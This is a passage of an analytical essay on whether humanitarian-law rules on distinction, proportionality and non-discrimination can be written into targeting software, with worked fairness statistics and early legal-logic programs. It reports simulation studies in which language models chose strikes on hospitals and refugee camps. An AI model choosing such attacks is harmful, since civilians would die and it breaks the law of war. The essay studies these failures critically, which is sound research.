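The reasonable commander standard replaces the problem of defining "excessive" with that of defining "reasonable", and no treaty lists the properties of a reasonable person. But the standard does suggest that a programmer could build the software without defining "excessive", by showing thousands of cases to experienced officers and training a classifier to predict their verdicts. Some philosophers think no such program could reproduce the judgement behind the verdicts.

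### Can anyone codify moral judgement?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defended this view in 2015, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. In outline, their argument is:

1. Nobody can capture moral judgement in a list of rules that would give the right answers to someone who has no moral judgement.
2. Moral judgement therefore requires other abilities. These might include perceiving some facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, experiences of a certain kind, or adjusting principles and verdicts on cases until they fit together.
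3. Robots cannot, even in principle, have these abilities.
4. Robots therefore cannot replicate human moral judgement, and it is morally problematic to deploy autonomous weapons in the hope that they will.

The first premise goes back at least to 1979, when John McDowell argued that however carefully someone writes down what virtue requires, applying the rules mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Sharkey's case of soldiers who let insurgents pass with a coffin is an example. A programmer could add "do not fire on a funeral", but would then need an exception for a coffin full of rifles, and another for a real funeral at which someone has begun to shoot.

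Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a difficulty for this premise in 2000. People learn a word such as "cruel" from a limited number of examples and apply it to new cases, mostly in agreement with one another. They could hardly do so if cruel acts had no pattern in common. If people can learn the pattern from examples, a machine might too, even if nobody can state it as a list of rules.

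McDowell's defenders can answer that only someone who already cares about cruelty sees the pattern, since a slap, a joke and a silence can all be cruel but have nothing physical in common. Language models weaken this answer somewhat, because they learn from text in which people have already described acts as cruel, kind or excessive, and so do not have to find the pattern in physical movements. A weapon that starts from a camera image lacks these descriptions unless another program first turns the image into words.

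The third premise is the least secure. It is most plausible for moral experience, since nobody knows how to build a machine that feels horror, but a person can often judge a strike correctly without feeling anything at the time. It is much less plausible for adjusting principles to fit cases, which people can do on paper. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that a machine would not act for the right reasons even if its decisions matched or improved on human ones. This objection concerns why the machine fires, so it would apply whether the weapon's definitions were perfect or vague.

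The legal standard in Galić is also lower than moral correctness, since it requires only a decision that a reasonable person could have made. Applying the rule against shelling a marked hospital usually takes little moral judgement, while deciding whether harm is "excessive" takes a great deal. The argument is therefore strongest against programs that would decide on proportionality. Whether IHL requires a human to assess proportionality, as the ICRC (2026) holds, is a separate question.

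### Experts who disagree

A program that copied expert judgement would need experts who agree. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman and colleagues asked experts in the law and ethics of war, including military officers, to judge whether civilian harm in hypothetical attacks was proportionate. Their answers differed so much that the researchers doubted whether the proportionality principle gives civilians reliable protection.

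Disagreement of this kind affects software when engineers try to derive a rule from people's answers. Suppose ten officers are asked for the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a particular ammunition depot, and they answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The average is 9.6. A program that used it as a limit would approve an attack expected to kill eight civilians, which seven of the ten officers would reject. The median, which lies between three and five, would be a better guide to the group, but an engineer who chose it would be deciding what the law permits.

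A high rate of agreement can also mislead. Suppose that two officers each approve 80 of 100 proposed strikes and reach the same verdict on 76. If they had decided independently, they would still have agreed on about 68, because both say yes so often:

> agreement by chance = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%
>
> share of the possible improvement over chance = (76 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 25%

Statisticians call the second figure Cohen's kappa. A manufacturer's program that matched expert verdicts in 76% of cases might have done no better than this.

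Defenders of automation can fairly say that inconsistent human judgement is a poor standard by which to reject machines, since two similar villages should not receive different protection because different officers were on duty. But a program that always accepts fifty deaths is consistent and still far worse than most of the imaginary officers. In a footnote to their 2013 article, Sharkey and Suchman concede that people often fail at these assessments but deny that this justifies more automation. They recommend better training, closer monitoring and more accountability. Those measures could reduce careless disagreement, but they would not settle which of two careful officers values the depot correctly.

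US military planners use a non-combatant casualty value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. According to Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, the value for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008 was reportedly 35, and strikes above it went to the Secretary of Defence. The value only determines who must approve a strike. An attack expected to kill twenty people could still be disproportionate, so a commander who treated every attack below the value as lawful would be misusing it.

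The Israeli officers who described Lavender told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed attacks on a single junior militant that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. If their disputed account is right, the army set a limit on civilian deaths in advance for a whole class of targets, without weighing the military advantage of killing each man.

Sharkey appeals to intuition, quoting an American Air Force pilot, Colonel David Sullivan, who asked how engineers would build software with a "gut instinct or sixth sense". Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that it can be trusted where the environment is regular and people can learn from prompt feedback. A firefighter who senses that a floor is about to give way soon finds out whether he was right. An officer who orders a strike may never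 learn how many of the dead were civilians, and no later event reveals whether the number was excessive. Experience may therefore teach him to spot an ambush without teaching him to judge proportionality.

### What machines knew in 2010 and what they know in 2026

Sharkey's statement that computers have no common sense was close to the usual view in his field. Since 1984 the Cyc project had been entering everyday facts into a database by hand, but it had not produced a program that understood the world as well as a child does. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed testing programs with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and asking what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. People answer easily because they know about trophies and suitcases. At the first competition, in 2016, the best program got 58%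 right, not much better than guessing.

In 2019 researchers published WinoGrande, a set of some 44,000 harder problems of the same type. People scored 94%, and the best programs at the time scored between 59% and 79%. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. In 2022 Vid Kocijan and colleagues had written a history of the original test, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, but they did not think that its defeat had solved common-sense reasoning.

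As of 2026, the best language models answer almost any ordinary question about suitcases, kitchens or bus journeys, and tests made up of such questions no longer distinguish the leading models. The models still make odd mistakes, for instance when a question resembles a famous riddle but has a different answer. Even so, premise 4 is out of date as a general claim about computers.

Sharkey's 2012 suspicion that human-level discrimination may be computationally intractable was always doubtful. In 2016 Suchman wrote that it "would appear to be" intractable, citing a 2008 article by Sharkey. Many intractable problems have good approximate solutions, which delivery companies use every day to plan their routes. Soldiers do not apply the principle of distinction perfectly either, so a machine could match them without an exact method.

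Sharkey's third obstacle also included battlefield awareness, which progress on everyday questions helps much less. A footnote in Suchman's paper defines situational awareness as an understanding of the operational environment, including its political, cultural and economic sides. This requires facts about a particular place and day, whereas everyday knowledge covers what is usually true, such as that farmers often work at dawn. A model trained on thousands of books about farming may still have no information about whether a particular farmer has a field on the other side of the road.

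### Tests of language models on humanitarian law

In 2012, Human Rights Watch discussed quantitative algorithms for analysing combat and "strong" AI that would try to mimic human thought. It expected that machines using either would still lack the human qualities that the law requires. Language models fit neither description well, because they imitate what people write. Researchers can at least test how these models apply the rules.

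John Mavi and colleagues report in a 2025 paper that most of the eight leading models they tested refused prompts that openly violated IHL, though the clarity of the refusals varied. Adding a safety instruction improved the explanations in most models. Requests in technical language or for computer code exposed more weaknesses. The test shows whether a model recognises and declines an openly unlawful order, but officers who break the law by accident, or who persuade themselves that a strike is proportionate, do not phrase their orders that way.

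Drinkall instead tested what models choose when nobody tells them to break the law. He adapted a simulation that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues built in 2024 to study escalation. Six fictional countries, all controlled by the same model, face an air conflict for 14 turns. On each turn, every country picks up to three actions from a list of 30 that includes diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes. A second prompt summarises the results for the next turn. Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 through 30 simulations each, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

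Five of the possible strikes hit military targets, five hit dual-use targets such as a port or a power station, and five hit civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall counted every strike on a civilian target as a breach of distinction. To compare how much harm the models would tolerate, he gave each dual-use and civilian target a simulated death toll, averaged from three real attacks in a conflict database. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30, a civilian hospital as 210 and a residential area as 221.

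All three models attacked civilian targets. Drinkall reports breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%, which would be 5 and 20 of a model's 30 simulations. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average simulated harm of a dual-use or civilian strike was 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the simulations, this average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have made the models look more restrained.

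Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make at most 252 choices per simulation. LLaMA's civilian strikes are about 1.4% of that maximum and Gemini's about 0.4%, whereas countries choosing all their actions at random would have made about 42 such strikes, or 17%. The models clearly avoid civilian targets in general. However, the low percentages don't excuse the strikes, since a commander who deliberately bombed a refugee camp once in every few hundred decisions would be a war criminal.

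The test also leaves out the hardest part of distinction. The targets have names like "Refugee Camp" and "Civilian Hospital", so the model never has to identify a building or who is inside. In terms of Sharkey's rule, Drinkall has already entered the value of civilian(x), so a strike on the camp shows a failure to obey the rule, not to classify the target. The categories are also fixed, so a power station is always dual-use, even if the enemy's army has stopped drawing electricity from it.

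Drinkall warns that the harm values are rough. They do not account for the time of day, population density or any warning, and one very deadly incident can distort an average of three. Strikes on military targets receive no value, although a weapons factory usually employs civilians. He also says that the results cannot predict how models adapted for military use would behave. More capable models have since succeeded all three. The study is best read as a comparison of models and as evidence that these three did not reliably follow a simple rule through a long crisis.

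This result, together with the refusals that Mavi and colleagues recorded, also suggests that a model that recognises a rule in one setting may not obey it in another. The two studies used different models and prompts, so they cannot establish this for any one system. An army could check a particular model by giving it both tests.

### From a described scene to a real one

A model's answer about a written scene depends heavily on how the writer describes it. Someone who writes "a farmer repairing a water pipe at night" has already decided that the man is a farmer and the object is a water pipe. Describing the same scene as "a man handling a metal tube beside a military road" may change the answer. In a real operation, the program or an analyst would have to write the description, and any mistake in it would enter the legal reasoning as fact.

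Standard cases may also be poor tests of a model, because textbooks, court judgments and ICRC guidance discuss many of them, and the model may have learned from those texts. A convincing answer about a driver who takes shells to the front may reflect the published discussion more than an ability to judge such cases. Testers can change the details or write new cases, but they need experts to supply the right answers, and experts disagree about proportionality.

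A program that does well on a small test may also make many errors in use. If it answers 300 cases without a mistake, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 1% (3 divided by 300). Over 20,000 decisions, an error rate just under that limit would mean nearly 200 mistakes. The calculation also assumes the 300 cases are a random sample of the situations the program will meet, and nobody can draw such a sample before the war has started.

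Suchman cites a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s debate over the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan for defence against nuclear missiles. Testers can check whether software correctly carries out its specification, but they cannot use a simulation to show that it will recognise the real conditions to which the specification applies. Suchman thinks only repeated trials under realistic conditions, or experience of the system in use, could show this, and that neither is possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences.

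She is too pessimistic about systems that only advise. An army could run such a program beside its human analysts for months, record its answers without acting on them, and investigate a random sample on the ground. That would give an error rate for distinction, but not for proportionality, because an investigator can count the dead but cannot observe whether the number was excessive. The rate would also go out of date as enemy fighters adapt, for example by carrying stretchers once they learn that the program advises against attacking people who do.

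## Non-discrimination: two meanings, and whether either can be written as a formula

A single error rate for a town can hide large differences between groups of residents. A program might be right about almost everyone who speaks the majority language and wrong about a fifth of the minority, because its training data contained little about their phone habits. Critics would call it discriminatory, but in writing about war "discriminatory" has two nearly opposite meanings.

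In the ethics of war, discrimination is the duty to tell fighters from civilians and attack only the fighters. When Sharkey described the Harpy as a weak form of discrimination, he meant that it did too little of this. In the Geneva Conventions, non-discrimination is the duty not to treat people worse because of their race, religion, sex or similar characteristics. The treaties call such treatment "adverse distinction", which is confusing because distinction is also the modern name for the duty to tell civilians from combatants. An army that attacked only enemy soldiers but refused medical care to wounded prisoners of one faith would satisfy the rule of distinction but violate the ban on adverse distinction.

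Specialists still use "discrimination" in both senses. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a report by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, is about unequal treatment, but its summary of the law also calls the ban on indiscriminate attacks the "rule of discrimination".

### What the treaties forbid

All four Conventions of 1949 contain the same Article 3, which sets minimum standards for conflicts inside a country. It protects people who take no active part in hostilities, including soldiers who have laid down their arms. A party must treat them humanely and may not treat anyone worse because of race, colour, faith, sex, birth, wealth "or any other similar criteria" (ICRC, *Commentary of 2016, Article 3*, 2016). Article 27 of the Fourth Convention gives protected persons equal consideration, without adverse distinction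 based "in particular" on race, religion or political opinion. Article 75 of Additional Protocol I has the longest list, adding language and national or social origin, among other grounds (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). The article covers people in the power of a party to the conflict who have no better protection under another rule.

The forbidden grounds can be written as a rule with two parts:

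> forbidden(g) if listed(g) or similar(g, the listed grounds)

A computer can look up the first condition in a table, but the second needs someone to decide what the listed grounds have in common. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* points out that the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court names age and ethnic origin and replaces "sex" with "gender". *Or any other similar criteria* (2021), an article about detainees, examines whether the phrase in common Article 3 covers sexual orientation and gender identity, with the aim of bringing them under the ban. According to Fortin's *If it ain't broke, don't fix it* (2026), the ICRC's 2025 commentary also revised its treatment of gender and marginalised groups under Article 3. Drafters cannot avoid what Waismann called open texture, but they left this list open on purpose. A programmer could add each new ground once lawyers had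 agreed on it, but could not write code to identify the next one.

The word "adverse" also matters, because the law permits and sometimes requires unequal treatment. Doctors may treat the most urgent cases first, but the ICRC notes that only medical grounds may justify a distinction among the wounded. Under Article 70 of the Protocol, children, expectant mothers and nursing mothers have priority when relief supplies arrive. Article 75 requires separate quarters for detained women unless they are housed with their families. A program managing a relief convoy or detention camp would therefore break the law if its designers had removed age and sex from its data to make it impartial.

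Identical treatment can be adverse too. SIPRI gives the example of a camp that serves every prisoner the same meal, regardless of what their religions allow them to eat. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination. An example of direct discrimination is withholding food from prisoners because of their sexual orientation.

To separate lawful from unlawful distinctions, SIPRI uses four criteria from the work of the lawyer George Dvaladze, who draws on human rights law. As a rule, they look like this:

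> adverse_distinction(x) if worse_off(x, y) and comparable(x, y) and because_of_status(x) and not justified

Here y is a person from another group who fares better than x. It is often easy to establish whether x is worse off. Judgement is needed mostly to apply the terms "comparable" and "justified". Suppose that guards search prisoners of one faith twice as often as other prisoners, and explain that the last two men to escape were of that faith. A program could verify the two escapes, but somebody would have to decide whether they justify the searches.

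### Three ways to count

Computer scientists have tried to replace such judgements with statistics. Much of their work grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants because, among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. The manufacturer replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, since black and white defendants who received it reoffended at about the same rate. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that both statements were true because the two sides were using different measures of fairness.

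Three measures matter most here, and each can be stated for a program that flags people as fighters:

- Equal selection rates: the program flags the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: it wrongly flags the same share of each group's civilians and misses the same share of each group's fighters.
- Equal meaning of a score: people with the same score are equally likely to be fighters, whichever group they belong to. If the program gives only a yes or a no, this must hold for the people it flags.

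Imagine a district with 1,000 people who speak a northern language and 1,000 who speak a southern one. There are 200 fighters among the northerners and 50 among the southerners. A program flags 90% of the fighters and 10% of the civilians in both groups:

| | Northerners | Southerners |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 180 of 200 | 45 of 50 |
| Civilians flagged | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of the group flagged | 26% | 14% |
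| Chance that a flagged person is a fighter | 69% | 32% |

The error rates are equal, but the selection rates are not, and a flag is more likely to be correct for a northerner than for a southerner. An officer who has learned from experience with northerners that the program is usually right would be wrong about two out of three flagged southerners.

Equal selection rates are a poor goal for a weapon. Even a perfect program would flag 20% of the northerners and 5% of the southerners. To flag 20% of both groups, it would have to list at least 150 southern civilians, which the rule of distinction forbids. Chouldechova finds this measure hard to justify for predictions of reoffending and sets it aside, though it may suit decisions about jobs or university places.

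One could instead require that flagged people be equally likely to be fighters in both groups. If engineers improved the program until it flagged only 20 southern civilians, while still flagging 45 southern fighters, 69% of the flagged people in each group would be fighters. But the program would now wrongly flag 10% of northern civilians and only 2% of southern ones. An innocent northern shopkeeper would be almost five times as likely to be flagged as an innocent southern one.

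### The impossibility results

The conflict does not come from a badly chosen example. Let p be the share of fighters in a group, v the chance that a flagged person is a fighter, and m the share of fighters whom the program misses. In a group of N people, it flags pN(1 − m) fighters. For every fighter it flags, it also flags (1 − v)/v civilians. Dividing the number of flagged civilians by the (1 − p)N civilians in the group gives the share f whom it wrongly flags, which is Chouldechova's equation:

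> f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their f must also differ. The first factor is 1/4 for the northerners and 1/19 for the southerners, which explains the fivefold difference in risk. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With equal v and m, black defendants who did not reoffend would have been about 1.6 times as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to receive a high-risk rating. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants.

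Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions: a score of 70% means a 70% chance of having the predicted property in each group, people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups, and people who lack it also receive the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the program predicts perfectly.

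The heart of the matter takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of fighters and y the average score of civilians, with the same values in both groups. If the scores are true probabilities, their sum in each group equals the number of fighters in it. Per person, that gives:

> p·x + (1 − p)·y = p
>
> y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

The left side of the second line is the same for northerners and southerners, but the right side is 1/4 for one and 1/19 for the other, so the equation cannot hold for both. The only exception is a perfect program, which gives every fighter a score of 1 and every civilian a score of 0, making the division undefined.

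Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only when one of these special cases nearly holds. The theorem does not depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a panel of intelligence officers would not remove the conflict.

Better evidence reduces the gap between the groups. The southerners have the same numbers as the invented town, so a second, independent check would again raise the chance that a flagged southerner is a fighter from 32% to 81%. For a flagged northerner, it would rise from 69% to 95%. The army would wrongly flag fewer people in both groups, but the share of fighters it missed would rise from 10% to 19%.

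### Is equality law too contextual for software?

The theorems show that someone has to choose between measures, but not that a programmer can't make the choice. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues for that stronger claim from European Union equality law. Under that law, a claimant has to show that a rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others. Judges decide case by case who belongs to the disadvantaged group, whom to compare it with, how large the disadvantage must be and which evidence counts. If the claimant shows this disadvantage, the other side may still justify the rule.

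European courts have mostly avoided fixed statistical thresholds for discrimination. Wachter and colleagues call this approach contextual equality and regard it as intentional and useful, because a disparity between groups that is acceptable in one setting may be intolerable in another, depending on the harm and the history of the group. An engineer who writes one metric and one threshold into a program decides in advance what disparity is acceptable in every case, a decision that belongs to the courts.

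They still see a use for statistics. People often notice discrimination by other people, because they hear an insult or see who gets the job. Someone whom a program rejects may never learn that it treats others better, so he would not know to complain. The authors also worry that a legal standard with no agreed measurements lets developers pick whichever metric makes their product look good. They therefore propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard statistic for judges to start from.

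The statistic compares a group's share of the people who get the bad outcome with its share of those who get the good one, then repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose an occupying army holds 100 northerners and 100 southerners, and a program recommends whom to release. Soldiers caught 60 of the northerners and 20 of the southerners with a weapon. In both groups, the program recommends holding 75% of the people caught with a weapon and 25% of the others. Northerners then make up 61% of the people it would hold and 41% of those it would release, which looks like bias. But the disparity disappears when people caught with a weapon are considered separately from the rest. Northerners make up 75% of both the held and the released in the first category, and a third of both in the second.

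A judge would still have to ask whether "caught with a weapon" was a fair basis for the comparison. If soldiers had searched northern houses more thoroughly and found more hunting rifles there, comparing only people caught with weapons would hide the bias. The judge can use the calculation to identify what to examine, but it is not enough to decide the case.

This argument is about EU law, which does not govern how armies fight. It applies in part to adverse distinction, because SIPRI's criteria also require a comparable person and allow a justification. But European claimants can go to court, while a family whose house a drone has hit will rarely find a judge to hear its complaint. If nobody will examine the context afterwards, leaving everything to context leaves the army unconstrained. That seems to me a reason to want some fixed tests in war, even if they are cruder than a court's reasoning.

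### Formal measures as partial tests

Most defenders of formal measures use a number to decide when somebody must investigate, and leave the verdict to people. They don't make the stronger claim that Wachter and colleagues reject, that a formula can give the verdict itself. US agencies adopted such a rule of thumb for hiring in 1978. If one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of discrimination, and the employer can then try to explain the gap.

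Even this modest rule depends on what one counts. In the imaginary district, the program flags 14% of southerners and 26% of northerners, a ratio of 54%, which fails the test. Counting the people it does not flag gives 74% of northerners and 86% of southerners, a ratio of 86%, which passes. A state that wanted such a test for targeting software would have to decide what to count before it saw the results.

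*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), subtitled "Or Why the Law is not a Decision Tree", compares the assumptions behind fairness metrics with the reasoning of the EU's highest court. It finds that both lawyers and computer scientists often leave their moral assumptions unstated. Metrics can still be used despite this criticism, provided that whoever chooses one explains which kind of inequality it is meant to detect.

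*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring* (2026) does this for language models that label reports of violence in West Africa. It uses "false legitimation" for labeling violence against civilians as a battle, and "false illegitimation" for the opposite mistake. Keeping the two apart is sensible, because an average would let one kind of error conceal the other. But the study also describes battles as legitimate, which is too generous, since soldiers in a battle can still carry out a disproportionate attack. The measure detects confusion between two labels and cannot establish that an attack was lawful. Drinkall similarly compared how often his models struck civilian targets in different regions.

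### Bias in targeting software

SIPRI's 2025 report draws on a workshop with 15 experts, who discussed imaginary weapons and decision aids. It defines bias as an unintended, systematic and unfair inclination towards or against certain people. A weapon that looks for one type of enemy tank is not biased in this sense. According to SIPRI, bias can kill civilians if the software mistakes them for fighters or fails to notice them.

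Mistaken identity often results from relying on a proxy. Prepaid phones may be a sign of militants in one province and ordinary in the next. Young men who carry rifles together may be going to fight, to hunt or to a wedding. Language, age, sex and dress raise the same problem as "military-age male", but they are not equally suspect. Dress, for example, includes uniforms, and Article 44 of the Protocol generally requires combatants to be recognisable. The Galić judgment allows such features as part of the evidence, but a profile that relies on them alone is much harder to defend.

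Deleting sensitive fields from the data does not prevent discrimination, because a program that never receives a person's religion can still infer much about it from his street, his first name and the days on which his phone is silent. Testers need the deleted information to detect such discrimination, since they cannot compare error rates for two faiths without knowing who belongs to which. SIPRI notes that collecting more local data can mean more surveillance of the people the data should protect.

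Failing to detect people affects proportionality. Suppose a planning program counts civilians by their active phones, and 90% of residents have one in a rich quarter but only 30% in a poor quarter. If a strike on either quarter would endanger ten people, the program reports nine in the rich quarter and three in the poor one. A commander who would accept three deaths but not nine approves only the strike on the poor quarter, although the expected harm is the same. None of the three measures for flagged people would reveal this, because the program has not flagged anybody. A tester would have to compare the share of residents the program detects in each quarter.

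Old data can cause the same failure. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict. A system trained on how people moved before the war may misjudge who can leave a building after a warning.

The workshop also considered a loitering munition that holds fire when it detects arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that people surrender in different ways in different cultures, and that a man with a broken shoulder may be unable to raise his arms. Surrender is also rare, so the training data contain few examples. The experts broadly agreed that a weapon that cannot recognise local forms of surrender could not lawfully attack people.

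SIPRI recommends that states test for bias when they review new weapons. Bias is harder to detect when it affects a small group. If a test includes 1,000 people and 30 of them belong to a minority, a program that makes no mistakes about those 30 could still have an error rate of almost 10% for the minority as a whole. The testers would need to seek out more members of the minority, since a larger random sample would mostly add people from the majority.

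### Which rule would unequal errors break?

It is settled that the ban on adverse distinction protects prisoners and other people in a party's power, but according to SIPRI, it is unclear whether the ban also limits the choice of targets. Those who argue that it does rely on a customary rule against adverse distinction in the application of IHL, and some states and experts have said that this rule covers targeting. But the part of the Protocol on methods and means of warfare does not mention adverse distinction, and Article 75 expressly covers only people in a party's power. A man whom a drone operator watches on a screen is not in the operator's power in the ordinary sense.

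In many cases the answer would make little difference. If an army knows that its software regularly mistakes minority civilians for fighters, and goes on attacking the people it flags, the attacks already violate the rule of distinction. SIPRI considers that an unreasonable targeting criterion with foreseeable, systematic errors falls outside the discretion the law gives armies. If the army did not know but could easily have found out, it may have broken the rule of precautions, since SIPRI thinks negligence may be enough to break that rule. An error that no reasonable test would have revealed may break neither rule.

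Equal error rates would not make a program lawful either. In the imaginary district, the program wrongly flags a tenth of northern civilians and a tenth of southern civilians. An army that fired at everyone on the list would be attacking 175 civilians, and it could not defend the attacks by showing that the error rates were equal.

The ban on adverse distinction would matter most where each attack, taken alone, satisfies the other rules. Suppose a court accepted 90% certainty as enough to attack, and an army required 90% for men of one religion and 98% for men of its own. Every attack would meet the lawful standard, so none would violate the rule of distinction. Only a ban on adverse distinction in targeting would make the double standard unlawful. A programmer could encode that ban quite easily by requiring the same threshold for everyone.

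A common threshold still leaves the problem of base rates. If northerners and southerners are flagged on the same evidence, 69% of the flagged northerners and 32% of the flagged southerners are fighters, so an officer who wanted to be at least 50% certain would attack the northerners and spare the southerners. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that scores which mean different things in different groups give a decision-maker a reason to treat the groups differently. The officer's probabilities would be correct, but among men flagged on the same evidence, language would determine who was attacked.

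Dvaladze's criteria do not settle this case, because the result depends on who is compared with whom. Among civilians, the northern shopkeeper is worse off because of his language, but among people who are equally likely to be fighters, the officer treats everyone the same. A formula that requires equal error rates uses the first comparison, and one that requires a score to mean the same thing for both groups uses the second, so choosing a formula means choosing what "comparable" means. In this case the officer can avoid the choice by following the law on doubt, which calls for information about the person. Neither a language nor a 69% chance derived largely from other people's conduct provides much of that, so the officer should look again before attacking anyone in either group.

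## Programs that tried to encode the rules

Programmers dealt with words like "comparable" long before anyone proposed putting the law of war into a weapon. In 1983 a group at Imperial College London translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981, which determines who is a British citizen, into the logic programming language Prolog. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the program, which became the standard example of legislation written as code.

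Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without legal help. The Act's first clause makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of the birth, a parent is a citizen or has settled there. As a first approximation:

> citizen(x) if born_in_UK(x) and born_after_Act_began(x) and parent(z, x) and (citizen(z) or settled(z), when x was born)

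The program replaces each condition with simpler ones until it reaches facts that a user can type in, such as a date of birth. Vague phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English" occur only at the bottom of this chain. Sergot and colleagues left them undefined and let the program assume that the vague condition holds and state the assumption in its answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, notes that a program can also set such a concept aside and ask the user to confirm that it is met. Where the Act lets a minister do something if he "thinks fit", Sergot's group added the condition that he has decided to do it.

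The program therefore applied a statute without definitions of all its terms, which premise 2 of Sharkey's argument seems to rule out. Sharkey could reply that a person still had to apply the undefined terms. An immigration official can do that with the file and several weeks to decide, but when a weapon is approaching a village, there may be no one available to do it.

The group had more trouble encoding "not" than "good character". Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the country counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Like the presumption of civilian status in Article 50, this rule settles a person's status when evidence is missing. Prolog, however, uses negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot prove it. A program with no information about the parents therefore concludes that they do not qualify, treats the contrary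 as shown, and refuses the child citizenship, which is the opposite of the Act's purpose. The group avoided this by asking the user to enter the negative facts. A programmer who encoded Article 50 carelessly could reverse its presumption in the same way.

The translation also exposed a gap in the Act, which did not seem to provide for a foundling whose parents turn up later and prove not to qualify.

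### Four ways to handle a vague term

Designers of legal software have mainly used four methods for vague terms, and "good character" can illustrate all of them.

Programmers can have the program ask a person, as the Imperial College group did. Different officials may give different answers, but the program records who gave each one.

Programmers can stipulate a definition for a vague term. British officials now do something similar without a computer. Under Home Office guidance, they should normally refuse an applicant who has received a prison sentence of at least a year. Such a rule is easy to program and treats people alike, but it will sometimes produce an indefensible result, such as refusing someone whom a foreign court imprisoned for peaceful protest.

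A third method compares the new case with past ones. In the 1980s Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, a program for American trade secret disputes. It described each decided case by factors, such as whether an employee had signed a confidentiality agreement. It then found the past cases most like the new one and produced arguments for both sides. For "good character", such a program would compare an applicant with people officials had accepted or refused.

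The fourth method is to write a general rule with exceptions. A program might presume good character unless the applicant has a serious conviction, but make an exception if the conviction was for peaceful protest. If somebody enters the conviction first and the reason for it later, the program withdraws its conclusion of good character and then restores it, which logicians call defeasible reasoning.

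IHL already has the form of rules with exceptions, such as the one for civilians who directly participate in hostilities, but a program would still have to establish that an exception applies. Precedents are harder to use because courts have decided few cases on proportionality, and armies keep most of their own targeting decisions secret. In the 1980s, Anne Gardner took a more modest approach with a program on contract law that tried to separate easy questions from hard ones, answer the easy ones and leave the hard ones to lawyers. Sorting cases may itself be difficult for a weapon, because it could mistake a farmer with a metal pipe for an easy case of a man with a mortar.

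### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to encode the law of war is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin and his students at Georgia Tech designed between 2007 and 2009 with US Army funding. Arkin named it after James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a safe speed. The software sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It can block the attack or change how the robot carries it out.

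The governor stores each rule, or constraint, as a record. The record contains a condition in formal logic, a description for human readers, the rule's origin, a switch that turns it on or off, and a label that marks it as a prohibition or an obligation. Prohibitions from the law of war go into a permanent database, which nobody can alter without special two-key permission. A second database contains the rules of engagement for the current mission. One prohibition reads roughly like this:

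> forbidden(a) if target_discriminated(a) and near_cultural_landmark(a)

Here, "discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The perceptual system is designed to assign each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a measure of certainty. The governor compares this measure with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot can look for a better view instead of attacking.

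The rules combine as follows:

> permit(a) if every prohibition is false of a, and at least one obligation is true of a, and the expected harm is acceptable

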